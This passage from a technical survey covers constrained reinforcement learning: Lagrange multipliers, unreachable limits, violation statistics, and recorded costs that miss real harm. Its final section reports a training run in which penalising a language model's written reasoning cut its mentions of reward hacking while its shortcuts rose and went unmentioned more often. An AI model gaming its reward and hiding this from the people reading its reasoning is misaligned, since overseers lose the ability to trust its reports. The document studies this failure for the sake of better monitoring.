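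This doesn't prove that the Lagrangian methods' networks could have met the limit while doing the task, because the planner, unlike them, received estimates of the obstacles' positions and computed a path around them. In a closer comparison, the researchers replaced the planner with a policy trained with PPO-Lagrangian to reach nearby goals safely. The average cost rose from zero to between 6.75 and 40.25 on the three tasks they tested. The replacement policy's cost never reached zero during its own training, even though its task was short and simple. That suggests a weakness in the training method, though a cost-only run with the same network would have been better evidence.

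The costs in the table are also noisy. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on the harder car task fell from 54.02 to 4.16 in a second evaluation. The second evaluation let episodes continue after a success, but only 1% of episodes had succeeded in the first, so that change can hardly explain the drop. Each evaluation used only 50 episodes per policy, so a few episodes with very high costs could have produced the 54.02.

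In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) ran PPO-Lagrangian at two limits, 2 and 25. They state that the stricter limit gave the worst results for both reward and safety, but their figures support this better for reward than for safety. The last column gives the lowest average cost on the task among the methods they tested.

| Task | Return, limit 2 | Return, limit 25 | Cost, limit 2 | Cost, limit 25 | Lowest cost |
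|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, level 1 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 13.5 | 19.7 | 1.5 |
| Point Goal, level 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 35.9 | 33.7 | 0 |
| Point Push | 1.5 | 4.4 | 33.5 | 24.2 | 1.8 |
| Point Button | 0.2 | 3.7 | 43.7 | 33.6 | 0.3 |
| Car Goal | 3.5 | 18.4 | 7.5 | 30.5 | 0 |
| Doggo Goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21.8 | 0 |
| Ant Goal | 0.2 | 5.1 | 0 | 23.6 | 0 |

The stricter limit gave a higher final cost in three tasks and a lower one in four. The three increases are small compared with the spread between runs. On the button task, for example, the cost at a limit of 2 was 43.7 with a spread of 35.4. The average cost per step over all of training was lower under the stricter limit in six of the seven tasks and nearly the same in the seventh.

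On every task, at least one method had a cost of 2 or less, so the limit of 2 was reachable. It was also compatible with useful behaviour in most cases. The researchers' own method, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, earned 31.3 on Car Goal at a cost of 1.0, far more than PPO-Lagrangian earned at either limit. It is less clear whether useful behaviour was possible within the limit on the button task. The only method that met the limit there had a return of 0.1, so it barely pressed any buttons, while the researchers' method earned 10.0 at a cost of 5.4.

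Slow learning plausibly explains much of PPO-Lagrangian's failure. All the runs stopped after 5 million steps. On the goal task, the runs by Spoor and colleagues that met a limit of 10 on average lasted 35 million steps. A longer run at a limit of 2 would test this explanation directly.

### Starting states from which harm is unavoidable

A few starting states can be enough to make a limit impossible to meet. If a share p of episodes start where every policy incurs a cost of at least c, the average cost can't fall below pc, however well the policy handles the rest.

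Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, test this on a simple system with a known exact answer. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction. It must stay within a distance of 1 from the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2. An object moving outwards at speed v needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so it will cross the edge if it starts any closer than that. With starting positions and velocities drawn evenly between −1 and 1, about one start in twelve is too close, and 350 of the 4,096 test episodes began this way. Under a 5% limit on unsafe episodes, λ would therefore rise forever even if the policy behaved perfectly.

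Where safety is possible, their method has the policy maximise return without any violation. Elsewhere, the policy minimises peak harm, meaning the worst violation at any moment of the episode. A learned filter moves each action that the policy proposes towards the nearest action predicted to be safe or, if there is none, towards the one with the least predicted harm. The object stayed safe from every start where that was possible. From the other starts, its average peak harm was 0.1499, which matched the exact solution. When the researchers cut the maximum strength of the penalty used to train the filter to a quarter, the share of safe episodes from the feasible starts fell from 100% to 0.01%. Someone who saw only the weakened version would have thought that safety was impossible from almost every start.

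Some methods look for states where a violation is unavoidable by giving each state its own multiplier. *Feasible Actor-Critic* shows that the multiplier of such a state grows without limit, for the same reason that a single λ does under an unreachable limit. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prevents this divergence by putting a large upper bound on the multipliers, which leaves the reward with almost no effect in those states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* steadies the multipliers by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. Slow learning or poor exploration can also inflate a state's multiplier, so a high value identifies a state worth investigating but doesn't prove that a violation there is unavoidable.

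For complex systems, nobody may know which states make a violation unavoidable. Zhang, Singh and colleagues also simulated a humanoid robot that receives a push near an area it must not enter, such as the space around a person. The robot stayed out of the area in 85.45% of episodes with their method and 21.53% without any safety measure. They examined the starts from which every method failed, but chose not to call them physically impossible. Their method's 14.55% failure rate is only an upper limit on the share of starts in that test from which no method could have succeeded.

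Hopeless states can also arise during an episode because the constraint covers too few future steps. In another braking example from Yang, Zheng and colleagues, a controller plans five steps ahead and requires only those steps to be safe. The car keeps its speed until it is too close to stop, and from then on no action can prevent the violation. Planning further ahead removes the problem. In a training log, such a constraint could look impossible to meet even though the mistake happened several steps before any cost appeared.

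### Constraints that conflict

Two limits can each be reachable alone but impossible to meet together. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier runs must drive no faster than 4 to limit noise and no slower than 6 to arrive on time. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for the two limits, its best speed is 10 − λ₁ + λ₂. The speed settles at 5, which breaks each limit by 1. With η = 0.1, both multipliers then grow by 0.1 per update, and their effects on the speed cancel.

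The log would show two rising multipliers, two flat costs and a policy that has stopped changing. Training with each constraint alone would show that each limit can be met on its own. To test both together, a run can ignore reward and minimise the larger of the two costs' excesses over their limits. Here the minimum would be 1, so no single policy could meet both limits. If it were zero or less, a single policy could meet both, and the multipliers would be rising because of how the policy was trained.

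Averaging or adding the excesses wouldn't work as well, because the two excesses add up to 2 at any speed between 4 and 6, so neither measure favors a fair compromise. If one requirement matters more, developers need to state that. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish hard constraints, such as avoiding collisions, from soft ones that allow some violation, and give the hard ones priority.

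### Choosing a remedy

Relaxing the limit is the simplest remedy, but the new limit needs to be some way above the lowest achievable cost. Suppose that cost is 30, the policy that achieves it has a return of 10, and the best return is about 40. The upper bound on λ is then about 30 at a limit of 31 but only about 6 at a limit of 35, so λ has much less far to rise during training.

Relaxing a limit on the average can also permit avoidable harm. If collisions are unavoidable in 8% of episodes and the new limit is 10%, the policy may cause collisions in another 2% if that increases its return. *Feasible Actor-Critic* avoids this by applying its constraint only to starting states where safety is possible.

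Minimising violations in states where they are unavoidable keeps the strict requirement everywhere else, but developers have to decide how to measure those violations. FAITH uses peak harm, and so does the method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which learns from existing data. Ganai and colleagues object that peak harm counts only the worst moment. If a robot starts 10 centimetres inside a forbidden area, staying there all day has the same peak as leaving at once. Their method minimises the discounted total of violations instead. For environments without randomness, they prove that this brings the system back to safety whenever some policy can, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1.

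In random environments, even the safest policy carries some risk, so a state may be neither safe nor hopeless. Ganai and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of a violation under the safest policy, and give harm more weight relative to reward as that probability rises. If the estimate is too high, the policy neglects its task for no benefit, and if it is too low, the policy pursues reward where it should be limiting harm.

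The minimum-harm approach can also reduce performance. In the humanoid test, FAITH's average return was 80.0, compared with about 116 for the best alternatives, because the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the robot might hit when it falls that way.

A designer can also change the task to remove the cases in which no policy can stay safe. In an example from So and colleagues, a car must avoid hitting the one in front, in weather that affects how hard it can brake. If training concentrates on the worst conditions, including a snowstorm in which a crash is certain, every policy scores equally badly and the car learns nothing about driving in good weather. Their method searches for the largest set of conditions in which a policy can stay safe, and trains on those. This protects people only if the same restriction applies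 in use, for example by keeping the car off the road in such a storm. Otherwise the car will meet the excluded conditions with no training for them. A lower speed limit, better brakes or longer-range sensors could make some of those conditions safe, but the cost-only run would then need repeating because the lowest achievable cost would have changed.

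## Violation rates, rare events and what an average hides

The limits discussed so far mostly apply to an average, and a policy can meet such a limit while a few of its episodes do great harm. Suppose 95 episodes out of 100 have no cost and the other 5 each have a cost of 400. The average is 20, which is below a limit of 25. The multiplier falls exactly as it would if every episode had a cost of 20, because the update rule uses only the average.

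### What "violations" can mean

The word "violations" refers to several different quantities in logs and papers. The table compares three policies with the same average cost. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each harmful step has a cost of 1.

| Measure | Rare disasters (95 episodes at 0, 5 at 400) | Steady (all at 20) | Frequent small excess (40 at 5, 60 at 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 20 | 20 | 20 |
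| Share of episodes above 25 | 5% | 0% | 60% |
| Share of steps with any cost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Worst episode | 400 | 20 | 30 |

The third policy looks worst by the share of episodes above the limit, but the first had the worst single episode. The share of harmful steps adds nothing here because it is the average cost divided by 1,000. It becomes informative when harmful steps differ in severity or episodes differ in length. The worst episode tends to be worse in a longer evaluation, so it means little without the number of episodes.

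Another measure covers the whole of training. Stooke and colleagues add up the excess over the limit at every update,

Σ_k max(0, J_C,k − d),

and use the total as a figure of merit. It matters most when training takes place on a real machine, where every violation does damage. It is a poor guide to the final policy, since 10 updates at 100 above the limit give the same total as 1,000 updates at 1 above it. Noise also inflates it. If the true cost is exactly at the limit and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 7, the readings exceed the limit by about 2.8 on average, counting those below it as zero. Over 1,000 updates, that adds 2,800 to the total.

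A limit on average harm can itself produce rare disasters. For a given λ, the policy accepts any harm that gains more than λ in reward per unit of harm. At λ = 0.5, it accepts 400 units of harm for a reward of 300, because the penalty is only 200, but refuses 20 units for a reward of 5, because the penalty is 10. The harm is therefore concentrated in the situations where it gains the most reward per unit, and the people in those situations bear all of it.

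### How many episodes a verdict needs

An average over n independent episodes has a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the cost between episodes. With 30 episodes and a standard deviation of 40, the standard error is about 7. A measured average of 20 then has a 95% interval from about 5 to 35, so it can't be distinguished from a true average of 25. Narrowing the interval to 5 on either side takes about 250 episodes.

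Rare disasters make this calculation unreliable. For the first policy above, the true standard deviation is 87, but 21% of 30-episode evaluations would contain no costly episodes. Their measured average, standard deviation and standard error would all be zero, so they would appear perfectly precise despite having missed all the harm. Another 45% of evaluations would contain at least two costly episodes, which would put the average above the limit.

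It is better to count rare events than to average them. If each trial has a violation with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of roughly 3/n. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 trials with no violations, but about 10% after only 30. A single violation in 300 trials raises the bound to 1.6%.

The count also bounds the average cost if an episode's cost has a known maximum. If that maximum is 400, then 300 episodes with no cost show that the average is at most about 4. Thirty such episodes show only that it is at most 38, which does not establish that a limit of 25 is met.

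The 1% bound assumes that the 300 trials are independent. Suppose they are instead ten replies to each of 30 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between replies to the same prompt. They then carry about as much information as 55 independent trials, and the bound rises to between 5% and 6%. Adding prompts would tighten the bound much more than adding replies per prompt.

### Checking often and choosing the best checkpoint

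These bounds apply to one policy that someone chose before seeing the test results. If 20 checkpoints each have a true violation rate of 1%, and each gets its own 300 trials, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no violations. Average cost has the same problem. If all 20 have a true average cost of 30 and each estimate has a standard error of 7.3, the lowest estimate will typically be around 16, well below a limit of 25.

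Developers can correct for repeated checks by dividing the permitted chance of error by the number of checks. With 20 checks, 300 trials without a violation support an upper bound of 2% on the violation rate instead of 1%. Alternatively, developers can choose the checkpoint using one set of episodes and test it once on a new set.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this separation to language model training. They divide the prompts into two sets, train a candidate model on one and test it on the other. They warn that repeated evaluation on the training set leads to overconfidence about whether the model will pass. Test results would also lead to overconfidence if developers kept adjusting a failed model and retesting it on the same prompts.

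### Differences between runs

More episodes give a better estimate of one policy's cost, but they don't show what another run with the same settings would produce. Spoor and colleagues report results for ten runs per setting, and some of those runs failed even though the average passed.

The argument uses the fact that costs can't be negative. Let m be the average cost of the runs and M the highest. Every run's cost c lies between 0 and M, so c² is at most Mc. Averaging over the runs shows that their variance is at most m(M − m), and therefore

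M ≥ m + variance/m.

The last column of the table gives this lower bound on the cost of the worst run.

| Task and method | Limit | Average cost and standard deviation | Worst run at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button, proportional-integral control | 25 | 24.9 ± 8.4 | 27 |
| Half-cheetah, plain update | 25 | 22.3 ± 15.1 | 31 |
| Half-cheetah, proportional-integral control | 25 | 16.8 ± 28.3 | 59 |
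| Half-cheetah, fixed penalty | 400 | 283.8 ± 427.6 | 863 |
| Half-cheetah, plain update | 400 | 315.4 ± 190.7 | 419 |
| Ant, proportional-integral control | 400 | 376.7 ± 132.1 | 418 |

Every average in the table is within its limit, but at least one run in every row exceeded it, and some rows probably had more. If the costs on the button task follow a bell curve, about half of the runs would exceed 25 and one in six would exceed 33. For the half-cheetah with proportional-integral control and a limit of 400, the average was 387 with a standard deviation of 62. The bound doesn't prove that any run failed there, but a bell curve would put about four runs in ten above the limit.

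The same data are relevant to Spoor and colleagues' question about training under a stricter limit than the real one. On the button task, proportional-integral control with a limit of 10 ended at an average cost of 15.6, with a standard deviation of 4.3. That average exceeds the limit of 10 but is more than two standard deviations below 25. Developers whose real requirement was 25 could therefore have trained with a limit of 10 and expected nearly every run to comply, but the return would have been 29% lower, 3.83 instead of 5.41.

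Papers would be easier to interpret if they also reported how many runs met the limit. Even then, if all ten of ten runs met it, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of future runs would violate it.

### A multiplier for each state

A single λ shows how strongly a constraint acts overall, but not in which states it acts. Some of the methods mentioned earlier use a network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state, which can show this. In theory, a positive multiplier marks a state where the constraint is at its limit, but in practice a high value can also mark a state where safety is impossible.

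*BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used such a network to train robots for tasks like plugging in a phone charger. A fixed model proposes movements from camera images and instructions, and the policy learns to refine these proposals. A human operator takes over when the robot is about to fail, and another network learns to predict how the operator would correct each proposal. The constraint keeps the policy close to the predicted correction. It is tightest in the directions of movement that operators correct consistently.

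On the phone-charging task, the multiplier λ stayed near zero in states where the policy already agreed with the predicted correction and was large in states where the constraint was active. A single multiplier for all states would have averaged over the two groups, making it too large for the first and too small for the second.

The violation rate settled well above zero. "Violation" here means disagreement with a predicted correction, which isn't necessarily harmful. Zhao and colleagues consider this rate normal, because new corrections keep adding states in which the policy disagrees with the operator. The trained robot still succeeded in all 60 test trials. The training batches also give extra weight to difficult moments, because half of each batch comes from human-corrected data, although operators controlled the robot for only 12% of the steps in this task. A violation rate computed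 from those batches would differ from the rate in normal operation.

Because all the multipliers come from one network, a value in one state can reflect what happened in another. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains how this makes training unstable. Let F(x) be the violation at state x, w the network's weights and η the step size. The usual update of w changes the multiplier at another state x′ by about

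η F(x) ∇λ_w(x)·∇λ_w(x′),

where ∇λ_w(x) is the direction in which changing the weights raises λ at x fastest. If the dot product is 80% of its value when x′ = x, a violation that raises λ by 1 at the edge of a hazard also raises it by 0.8 at a safe point nearby. The policy then becomes too cautious there. Forgetting causes the opposite error. As the policy changes, it visits different states, and updates made for those states can erase the penalty at a hazard that is still dangerous.

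The paper's remedy combines the penalty on squared violations mentioned earlier with a different way of updating the multipliers. It calculates the value λ should have at each state after the update, max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)), where ρ is the weight of the penalty, and trains the network to match that value. A version that kept the penalty but updated the multipliers in the usual way oscillated more.

Maps of the multiplier λ show how much the training method can affect the diagnosis. In a task where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, the new method's multipliers fell inside the obstacles as the robot's speed increased, because a fast robot leaves them sooner. They rose around the obstacles, because a fast robot needs more room to brake. An older multiplier network gave high values almost everywhere at high speed. Anyone relying on that map would have thought the constraint was active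 in places where the robot was safe. Comparing the multipliers with the costs measured in each region would reveal the error.

### A multiplier for each training example

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) applies the same idea to language models, giving each training example its own limit and multiplier. The paper tests this on ranking search results, deciding when to use a software tool, and refusing unsafe requests. The table shows the average constraint value among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

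| Method | Ranking | Tool use | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 105 | 16 | 0.32 |
| Limit on the average | 120 | 18 | 0.31 |
| Limit on each example | 2.4 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

With a fixed penalty or a limit on the average, the models satisfied the constraint by a wide margin on easy examples and violated it badly on hard ones. On the ranking task, tightening the average limit didn't reduce the largest violations, so it mostly affected examples that already met the constraint. Raising the fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but not the largest ones.

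Separate limits also improved the main objective on the ranking and refusal tasks compared with a limit on the average. Hounie and colleagues say they did so on all three tasks, but on tool use the average loss was 7.5 with separate limits and 7 with a limit on the average. That difference is well within the variation between runs.

In the refusal task, the model with separate limits refused every unsafe prompt in a held-out set of 600. If the prompts were independent and nobody used them to choose the settings, this bounds the failure rate at about 0.5%. But the bound covers only prompts of that kind and failures as the test defined them, and the test counted any response that opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" as a refusal. On a different set of prompts, a classifier judged 96% of the responses harmless.

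Each example's multiplier, λ, changes only when that example appears in a batch. The models went through the data ten times, so each λ is the result of about ten updates, too few to show whether it has settled. The ranking of examples by λ is therefore more useful than the values. People can inspect the top-ranked examples to see whether they are hard, mislabelled or in conflict with the rest of the task.

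If an example can't meet its limit, its λ keeps growing for as long as training continues. To prevent this, Hounie and colleagues let the method raise an example's limit by an amount u, with a penalty of βu². At the optimum, λ equals the derivative of this penalty, so λ = 2βu. With β = 10, an example that stays 0.5 above its original limit has a λ of 10. A settled, positive λ therefore no longer means that the example meets its original limit. In the refusal task, letting limits rise reduced the share of responses judged harmless from 96% to 77% with β = 20 and to 60% with β = 10.

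### Limits on probabilities and whole distributions

Developers can also limit how often harm occurs. If an episode counts as 1 when its cost exceeds 25 and as 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a bad episode, and the usual multiplier works unchanged. The policy with rare disasters would fail a 1% limit because 5% of its episodes are bad. But a cost of 26 counts as much as a cost of 400. A limit on the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes would account for severity, but the estimate is noisy because a batch of 30 episodes has only one or two in that group.

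*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced a framework for high-confidence constraints, in which a training procedure must return a model that satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. This probability is over the random sample of data, not over individual responses. With enough test episodes, the policy with rare disasters would pass a high-confidence test of whether its average cost is below 25.

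Chittepu and colleagues apply this framework to language models, with a second model that scores the harmfulness of each response. Their test calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

average + t·s/√m,

where m is the number of test responses, s their standard deviation, and t a value from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ and m. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found", and the developers can go back to the original model. Suppose the limit is 25, the measured average is 20, the standard deviation is 40 and δ is 5%. With 30 responses the bound is 32, so the model fails. With 250 responses it is 24, and the same model passes. A failed test may therefore mean only that there was too little data.

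The bound assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption when harm is rare and severe. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only independent samples and a known range of costs but needs many more responses. With costs between 0 and 400, it would take about 9,600 responses to show from a sample average of 20 that the true average is below 25.

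To make passing more likely, the method trains the model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. If the multiple were chosen to match the test with 250 responses, the average cost would settle near 21 under a limit of 25, with λ still positive. The constraint would be binding, because the average plus its safety margin would be at the limit. In an ordinary log, the same combination would suggest a leftover penalty. The model can also satisfy the constraint by making its costs less variable, without lowering their average.

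Other constraints apply to the whole distribution of costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) mentions one based on dominance. In its simplest form, dominance means that for every cost level, the policy exceeds it no more often than a reference policy does. Neither the policy with rare disasters nor the steady one dominates the other, because the first exceeds a cost of 100 more often and the second exceeds a cost of 10 more often.

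Their own method keeps a limit on the average cost but leaves the language model unchanged. It samples responses to a small set of prompts, searches for the λ at which the predicted average cost meets the limit, and uses that λ to score new responses. They prove a bound on the error in λ from using a finite sample. Their formulas also imply that an error of e in the average cost shifts λ by about βe/Var(c), where β is the weight on staying close to the original model and Var(c) is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If costs hardly vary, even a small sampling error can shift λ a lot. If the sample contains none of the rare, high-cost responses, the search can return a λ of zero even when meeting the limit requires a penalty.

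Averages alone are not enough to check any of these constraints. The log needs to include the cost of every episode or response, its starting state or prompt, and the other records listed in the table.

| Constraint | What to record |
|---|---|
| Probability of a bad episode | Threshold for "bad", number of bad episodes, number of independent trials |
| Average of the worst 5% | Number of episodes in the worst 5%, and their individual costs |
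| High confidence about the average | Average, standard deviation, sample size, δ and the resulting bound, for training and test data separately, plus every test made on the held-out data, including failures |
| Whole distribution | Costs of the policy and the reference policy on the same starting states or prompts, and the cost levels at which the policy does worse |
| Separate limits for states or examples | Distribution of multipliers, how often each was updated, and the measured violation beside each large one |

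## When the recorded cost is not the harm

The multiplier, average cost, violation rate and worst episode all come from the same recorded cost. If that cost leaves out a harm, they can all look ideal while the harm continues. Suppose a warehouse robot's cost comes from a contact sensor on its front bumper. Ten thousand episodes without a recorded contact show that front collisions happen in fewer than about 3 episodes in 10,000, but the sensor can't detect collisions at the back, however many episodes are run.

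### Costs that are too narrow, too broad or avoidable

A recorded cost is too narrow if it is zero, or too low, in some cases where harm occurs. It is too broad if it is positive in cases where no harm occurs. It is avoidable if the policy can lower it without lowering the harm to match. The first two faults exist before training starts, so people can find them by examining how an unconstrained policy behaves. An avoidable cost may match the harm perfectly at that stage and stop matching only when a penalty makes the cost worth avoiding, as in the constructed run whose vehicle hid part of its cost.

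The vehicle from the constructed runs also shows how narrow and broad costs distort a verdict. The harm is the vehicle's speed, x. In the table, the narrow cost records half the harm, and the broad cost adds 3 harmless units.

| Recorded cost | Limit | Final speed | Final λ | Return | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (correct) | 6 | 6 | 4 | 42 | Binding |
| x/2 (narrow) | 6 | 10 | 0 | 50 | Slack |
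| x + 3 (broad) | 6 | 3 | 7 | 25.5 | Binding |
| x (correct) | 4 | 4 | 6 | 32 | Binding |
| x + 3 (broad) | 4 | 2 | Rises without end | 18 | Unreachable |

Halving the limit would correct for the narrow cost here, because that cost misses the same share of the harm at every speed. But changing the limit can't correct for a cost that leaves out one kind of harm entirely. If a household robot's cost counts collisions with furniture but not with pets, a tighter limit makes the robot more careful only around furniture, and it may pass closer to a pet to keep clear of a table.

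A cost function can be too narrow to capture some harm and still broad enough to count harmless behavior. In the running tasks of *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, each step in which a simulated robot exceeds a speed threshold adds 1 to the cost. The cost ignores how far the robot exceeds the threshold, so a robot could move dangerously fast for 25 steps and still meet a limit of 25. It would break the limit by running very slightly too fast for 26 steps, even with nothing nearby to hit.

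In the same paper's StarCraft tasks, the recorded cost covers more than the harm, probably on purpose. A team of simulated soldiers fights a scripted enemy, and each soldier lost adds 1 to the cost. If the battle ends with enemies still alive, each surviving soldier usually adds 1 as well. Without that rule, a team could keep its cost at zero by staying away from the enemy. But the rule also means that a team that loses all eight soldiers has the same cost, 8, as a team that keeps all eight out of the fight.

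This made one set of runs look worse than it was. The researchers used PID control with gains chosen for a different task, and λ passed 8 within 600 steps. The agents learned to avoid combat, and nearly every episode timed out at the full cost of 8. In a log of λ and cost, the limit would look unreachable and the whole team would seem to die each time, although the agents were hardly fighting. A separate count of soldiers lost would show the difference.

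### A cost model that misses the unsafe action

In many methods, the policy learns from a network's prediction of the recorded cost, and that prediction can be wrong even when the recorded cost accurately measures the harm.

The one-step problem mentioned earlier, from *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, is the extreme case. The agent chooses between two actions under a cost limit of zero. The safe action has a reward and a cost of 0, and the unsafe action has a reward and a cost of 1. The cost model's training data contained no example of the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions.

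The policy maximises r − λĉ, where ĉ is the predicted cost. This objective equals 0 for the safe action and 1 − λ × 0 = 1 for the unsafe one, so the policy chooses the unsafe action at every λ. Each episode then has a measured cost of 1, so the update rule adds η × (1 − 0) = η to λ. With a correct cost model, the unsafe action would score 1 − λ, and the policy would switch to the safe one once λ exceeded 1.

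If the update to λ also uses the faulty prediction, it adds η × (0 − 0) = 0, so λ stays at its starting value of zero. The table compares the three cases for η = 0.01.

| | Correct cost model | Faulty model, λ set from measured cost | Faulty model, λ set from predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ after 50 updates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| λ after 200 updates | 1.01 | 2 | 0 |
| λ after 1,000 updates | 1.01 | 10 | 0 |
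| Final action | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Final measured cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Final cost used to update λ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Apparent verdict | Binding | Unreachable | Slack |

Both policies with the faulty model do the same harm. Setting λ from the measured cost doesn't make the policy safer, but people can at least see from the rising λ that something is wrong. When λ is set from the prediction, the problem shows only in the measured cost, and a program that doesn't use that number may not log it.

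Logging both costs also helps locate the cause, since a predicted cost of 0 beside a measured cost of 1 suggests that the fault is in the cost model, not the limit. The effective weight shows why a larger λ doesn't help. The cost contributes 0% of the policy update even at λ = 10, because the predicted cost is the same for both actions and its gradient is therefore zero. But if the recorded cost also missed the unsafe event, the measured cost would be 0 too. λ would then stay at zero in all three cases, and the log would show no sign of a problem.

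### Biased predictions in practice

A cost model can cause trouble even if it detects some of the costs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated robots trained to do tasks among hazards using only camera images, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. Earlier work on robots with full information had set λ from the cost critic's average prediction over stored situations.

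When Hogewind and colleagues did this, the critic's bias was large enough to stop the robots from learning safe policies. Published techniques for reducing it didn't solve the problem. The researchers attribute the bias to the robots' limited view, the use of stored data from older policies, and the critic's learning from its own later predictions. They add that bias is doubly important in this design because the critic both guides the policy and sets λ. If a critic's predictions were all 10 too low, its comparison of actions wouldn't change, but under a limit of 25, λ would settle where the real cost was 35.

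To fix this, they set λ from the real, undiscounted cost of each training episode and used the critic only to guide the policy. With three runs on each of six tasks, the robots then ended with safe policies on nearly all of them. The exception was a four-legged robot, whose cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the step size of λ made it much safer but reduced its return. Hogewind and colleagues describe the original failure only in words and don't give the size or direction of the bias, although the failure to learn safe policies suggests that the predictions were too low.

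*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* measures a similar bias. Its agents learn mostly from episodes simulated by a learned model of their environment. In 17 of 18 runs, the simulated cost over 14 steps was lower than the real cost. The shortfall was 33% on a StarCraft task with eight soldiers on each side and 35% on a running task, though the latter was no larger than the variation between runs. If a model always predicted two thirds of the real cost and λ were set from its predictions, training with a limit of 25 would settle at a real cost of 37.5. The predicted cost in the log would be exactly 25, as it should be for a binding constraint.

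The paper proves that the gap between real and simulated cost is exactly

Σ_t γ^t [B_c(t) + γB_V(t)],

where B_c(t) is the average error in predicting the cost of step t. B_V(t) is the average error in predicting what happens next, measured by its effect on the predicted cost of the remaining steps. On the StarCraft task, the model's average error for single steps was under 1% of the real cost. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from simulated futures that are too safe.

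Training under a stricter limit can allow for such errors if the margin is large enough. With the paper's settings, a margin of 13.1ε_c + 83.2c_max·ε_P is guaranteed to be enough. ε_c bounds the average error in a step's cost, c_max is the range of possible step costs, and ε_P bounds the average error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ε_P is above 0.16, the margin is larger than any error the model could make. The researchers could not show from their logs that ε_P was even below 1, so the margin was useless in practice and they set λ from measured cost instead.

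They compared several ways of setting λ on the StarCraft task, with a limit of zero. The results are averages over three runs.

| How λ was set | Final λ | Cost | Share of battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| From predicted cost | 0.22 | 2.49 | 0.95 |
| From measured cost | 0.54 | 2.05 | 0.95 |
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 5.28 | 0.63 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| Fixed at 5 | 5 | 8.00 | 0 |

Predicted cost gave a much lower λ, but bias may explain only part of the difference. The predictions start partway through stored episodes, so even accurate predictions would be lower than the cost of a whole episode. The final costs of these two methods differ by 0.44, which is about the standard deviation between runs.

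Comparing fixed values of λ also tests the cost model. Raising λ from 0 to 1 cut the measured cost by two thirds, so the predictions must have distinguished at least some dangerous actions from safer ones. A small average error would not have shown this. Suppose a cost of 1 occurs on one step in 1,000. A model that predicts 0.001 at every step has no average error, but its predictions can't help the policy choose between actions. A model that always predicts 0 has an average error of only 0.001 per step and misses every harmful event.

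### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to learn how the model reached its answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to this reasoning. Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

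*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

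The solutions suggest that the model took more shortcuts, even though the recorded cost fell by 61%. If the run had used a constraint with a limit at half the starting level, the recorded cost would have ended below the limit. Anyone who logged only the penalised signal would naturally have concluded that the penalty had taught the model to take fewer shortcuts.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become roughly 126 by the end. Shortcuts without a mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those with a mention would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. The 61% fall in terms would therefore greatly overstate even the decline in openly mentioned shortcuts.

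In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the pressure also caused the 26% rise in signs of shortcuts, since training can encourage shortcuts whenever they score well. The evidence comes from a single small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in another model.

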